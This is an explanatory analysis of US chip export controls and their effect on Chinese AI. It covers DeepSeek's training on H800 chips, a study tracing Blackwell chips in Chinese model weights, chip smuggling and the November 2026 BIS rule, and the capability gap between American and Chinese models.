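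Falling prices make the investment in data centers harder to recover. If a task sells for a tenth of its old price after a year, a data center's owner has to sell far more of it, or move customers to more valuable work, before the chips wear out or become obsolete. Competition may also keep profits low. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Fortune during the selloff that AI companies had "momentary advantages" but no lasting protection from competitors. Investors could therefore be disappointed by their returns even if cheap models serve users very well.

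Weaker demand would also be expensive for Nvidia, whose commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. The company forecasts that sales will rise 12% next quarter, to $130 billion. But that quarter has an extra week, so weekly sales would grow by only about 4%.

High profits are the first argument against a bubble. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October 2026 quarter, and Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, has argued that profit growth supports the large AI companies' share prices, which are lower relative to expected earnings than those of the dot-com era. Demand for AI computing also exceeded supply in October 2026, and the price of renting it was rising. If companies had already built too much, chips would probably be idle and rents falling. The shortage is good evidence that customers want the computing power now,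 but some of them are AI developers who pay for it partly with investors' money. OpenAI, for example, said in November 2025 that it expected to lose money every year through 2028.

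## Whether DeepSeek showed that US chip export controls had failed

Davalos told listeners that DeepSeek had found a workaround to US export controls. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The US had kept powerful AI chips out of China.
2. DeepSeek built a rival to ChatGPT without them.
3. DeepSeek had therefore found a way around the controls that Washington had missed.

The US had kept some powerful chips out of China, but not the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rules and could at first sell it in China without a licence. US officials closed that gap in October 2023, 14 months before DeepSeek released V3.

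### What the rules restricted

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that passed two thresholds. A chip's links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, and the chip had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed:

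score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the H100's links to other chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulations but hardly at all for language models. For AI work, the H800 could calculate as fast as the H100.

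In October 2023, BIS dropped the link threshold, so a chip could need a licence for its computing speed alone. This change brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fast links but much less computing power.

| Chip | Computing score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
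| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Two weeks before the episode, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and controlled the export of some models' weights. Close allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The rule came too late to affect V3, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

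### Where DeepSeek's chips came from

DeepSeek has not published purchase records for V3's 2,048 H800s. Its owner, High-Flyer, reportedly bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before export controls applied to them. On the day of the selloff, Nvidia said the computing power behind DeepSeek's work was "fully export control compliant".

DeepSeek plausibly trained V3 without smuggled chips, since the training it described didn't require any. Whether it owned any is less clear. SemiAnalysis's estimate of its chips included H100s, which Nvidia could not have sold to China without a licence. Amodei's January 2025 essay divided DeepSeek's chips into those the US had never banned, those shipped before a ban, and some that smugglers had probably brought in, but this was an informed guess.

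### How V3's engineers coped with slower links

The 2,048 chips sat in 256 servers, eight to a server. Chips within a server exchanged data over NVLink, the connection that Nvidia had slowed for China. Data traveled between servers over a separate network, InfiniBand.

V3's design requires a lot of this traffic. DeepSeek's engineers spread the model's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. For each token, a chip had to send data to whichever chips held the eight chosen experts, then collect the results. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says communication between servers took about as long as computation. A chip that did these one after the other would have spent about half its time waiting.

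DeepSeek's solution was a scheduling method called DualPipe. Each chip handles two batches of text at once, calculating on one while data for the other travels over the network. Every training batch goes through the model both forwards and backwards, which gives DualPipe plenty of work to pair up. It cuts both passes into small pieces and runs pieces that need the network alongside pieces that need only the processor. If computing and communicating take one second each, doing them in turn takes two seconds, but overlapping them takes little more than one.

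The engineers also reduced the traffic between servers. Even the slowed NVLink carried about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, about three times the 50 that InfiniBand carried between servers. The router therefore sent each token to at most four servers. The token's data crossed InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then passed it to the right chips inside.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* adds that the team avoided tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits a single calculation across several chips, which must constantly exchange partial results, so slow links greatly reduce its speed. Moving data still took up 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, or about 15%.

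So DeepSeek's engineers did work around a hardware limit, but it was a fairly mild one. Engineers training V3 on H100s would also have had to deal with the slower network between servers. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule relied too much on limiting link speed. It is weak evidence about the 2023 rule, which restricts computing speed, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the 2023 rule would have blocked.

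### What the controls could achieve

Whether the controls had failed also depends on their aim. If the US wanted to stop Chinese companies from making any strong model, the controls had failed by January 2025. Better rules might not have helped much, because a buyer can probably get 2,048 chips past most controls. A more modest aim is to limit how many models Chinese companies can train, how much they can experiment and how many customers they can serve. Doing these things on a large scale takes far more chips, and large orders are harder to hide.

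Amodei defended the controls on this second ground. He expected the most advanced AI systems to need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. He was not surprised by DeepSeek's success, because he thought it had enough chips in January 2025. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has also argued that the controls matter more as AI computing grows, because Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, cannot match Nvidia in the quality or number of its chips. Controls also take effect slowly, because chips bought before a ban keep working for years.

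Some of this side's best evidence came from Liang, who said in a 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". V3's success could easily lead people to overlook the shortage he described.

On the other side, Rai told Bloomberg's listeners in May 2025 that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and to develop their own. Some Chinese experts agree. That same month, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Huang had sales to regain, but his point about competition doesn't depend on that. Huawei can win orders that Nvidia cannot fill and use the money to improve its chips.

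The claim about efficiency is only partly convincing. DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 around the H800's weaknesses, but their largest saving came from the mixture of experts, which cuts costs however many chips a company has. American labs have also become much more efficient without a legally imposed chip shortage. The claim about home-grown chips is stronger, although China's government was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022. Commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Council on Foreign Relations has supported both sides.

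### How policy changed after the episode

US policy then moved in both directions:

- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which halted sales. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences.
- December 2025: President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the H100's computing speed and more memory, so its computing score is more than six times the H20's.
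- May 2026: The Commerce Department issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.
- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips and added licence requirements for five countries.

The H20 halt and the H200 decision are hard to reconcile. Within eight months, the government blocked a chip that Nvidia had weakened for China, then allowed one that Nvidia had not weakened. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still could not be sold there without a licence.

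### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

Several Chinese companies seem to have used Blackwell chips anyway. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported traces of the chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. US officials and journalists had made similar allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot but had not published technical evidence.

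The method works because training starts from random numbers. These numbers depend on a starting value called a seed and on how the software divides the work among a chip's processing units. Hopper chips such as the H800 have 132 units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on each. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals in the published weights. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for one that reproduced those traces.

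With so many attempts, some combinations will match by luck. The researchers expected the best lucky match to reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation), but the strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the researchers reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

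This is strong evidence about which chips created the starting weights but weaker evidence about the later training, since a company could start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. Specially configured AMD chips, which the US also restricts, could also explain the traces, but the researchers ruled them out for V4-Flash and thought them very unlikely for the other five models. The weights also contain no record of where the chips were or how the companies got access to them, so the study does not establish that anybody broke the law.

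If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, the runs were fairly small. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, about as many chips as V3, though each Blackwell chip is much more powerful. Controls that let through a few thousand chips can still restrict a company that wants hundreds of thousands. The newest models that the researchers could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper, a chip generation that Nvidia introduced in 2022. One would expect this if the controls were leaking but still making the best chips hard to get.

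### Smuggling, renting and the November rule

A Chinese company can get computing power from restricted chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad. Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. At the $70,000 that Unemployment Labs uses as the price of a Blackwell chip, $3 billion would buy about 43,000 chips, many times the number V4-Pro seems to have needed.

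Renting raises different legal questions because the chips never enter China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales in May 2025. The US government says Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of the company.

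The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 deals with both routes. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned users. Worldwide, a seller also needs a licence if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries.

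BIS defines "significant" by the same computing score as before, added up over all the chips. The limit is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The cluster that trained V3 would have scored about 32 million, so a data center renting the same chips to DeepSeek today would be well over the limit. Earlier debate about the controls had often concerned much larger numbers of chips.

BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation, and it followed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's criticism that Commerce had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster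 calls some of the rule's statements about past arrangements "contestable", so there may be disputes over whether earlier renting was legal. It's too soon to know how well the rule works.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found V4-Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the best American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

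The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, V4-Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private results deserve more weight because developers can tune a model to public tests, and the answers can end up in its training data. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the outcome, but it committed to its tests in advance. GPT-5.5 led by 460 points on CAISI's combined scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4-Pro's.

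V4-Pro was cheap for its ability, but its price advantage was much smaller than R1's over o1. On seven tests, its cost ranged from 53% below to 41% above that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable.

An eight-month gap is close to average. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps of four to 14 months. If the controls had crippled Chinese AI, the gap should have widened. But a steady gap doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, because Chinese companies might have caught up without them.

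Later figures point to a smaller gap, but they measure different things. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. That is a rough guide to China's position, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the US and China at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

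Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the tests are, as V4-Pro's results on GPQA Diamond and PortBench show. In July, British and American government testers scored Kimi K3's hacking ability at 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models, Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

The most recent comparison is also mixed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that Moonshot's newest model had matched an American model within 93 days. On a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the model still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. These results fit a lag of several months, possibly shrinking, better than the claim that China has caught up.

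DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By Huawei's published specifications, each chip does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. On paper, the cluster would have roughly 40 times the computing power DeepSeek used to train V3. An order of that size supports Rai's point about home-grown chips. But the timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make, according to The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026). Huawei's limited production is also the main reason McGuire expects the controls to keep working.
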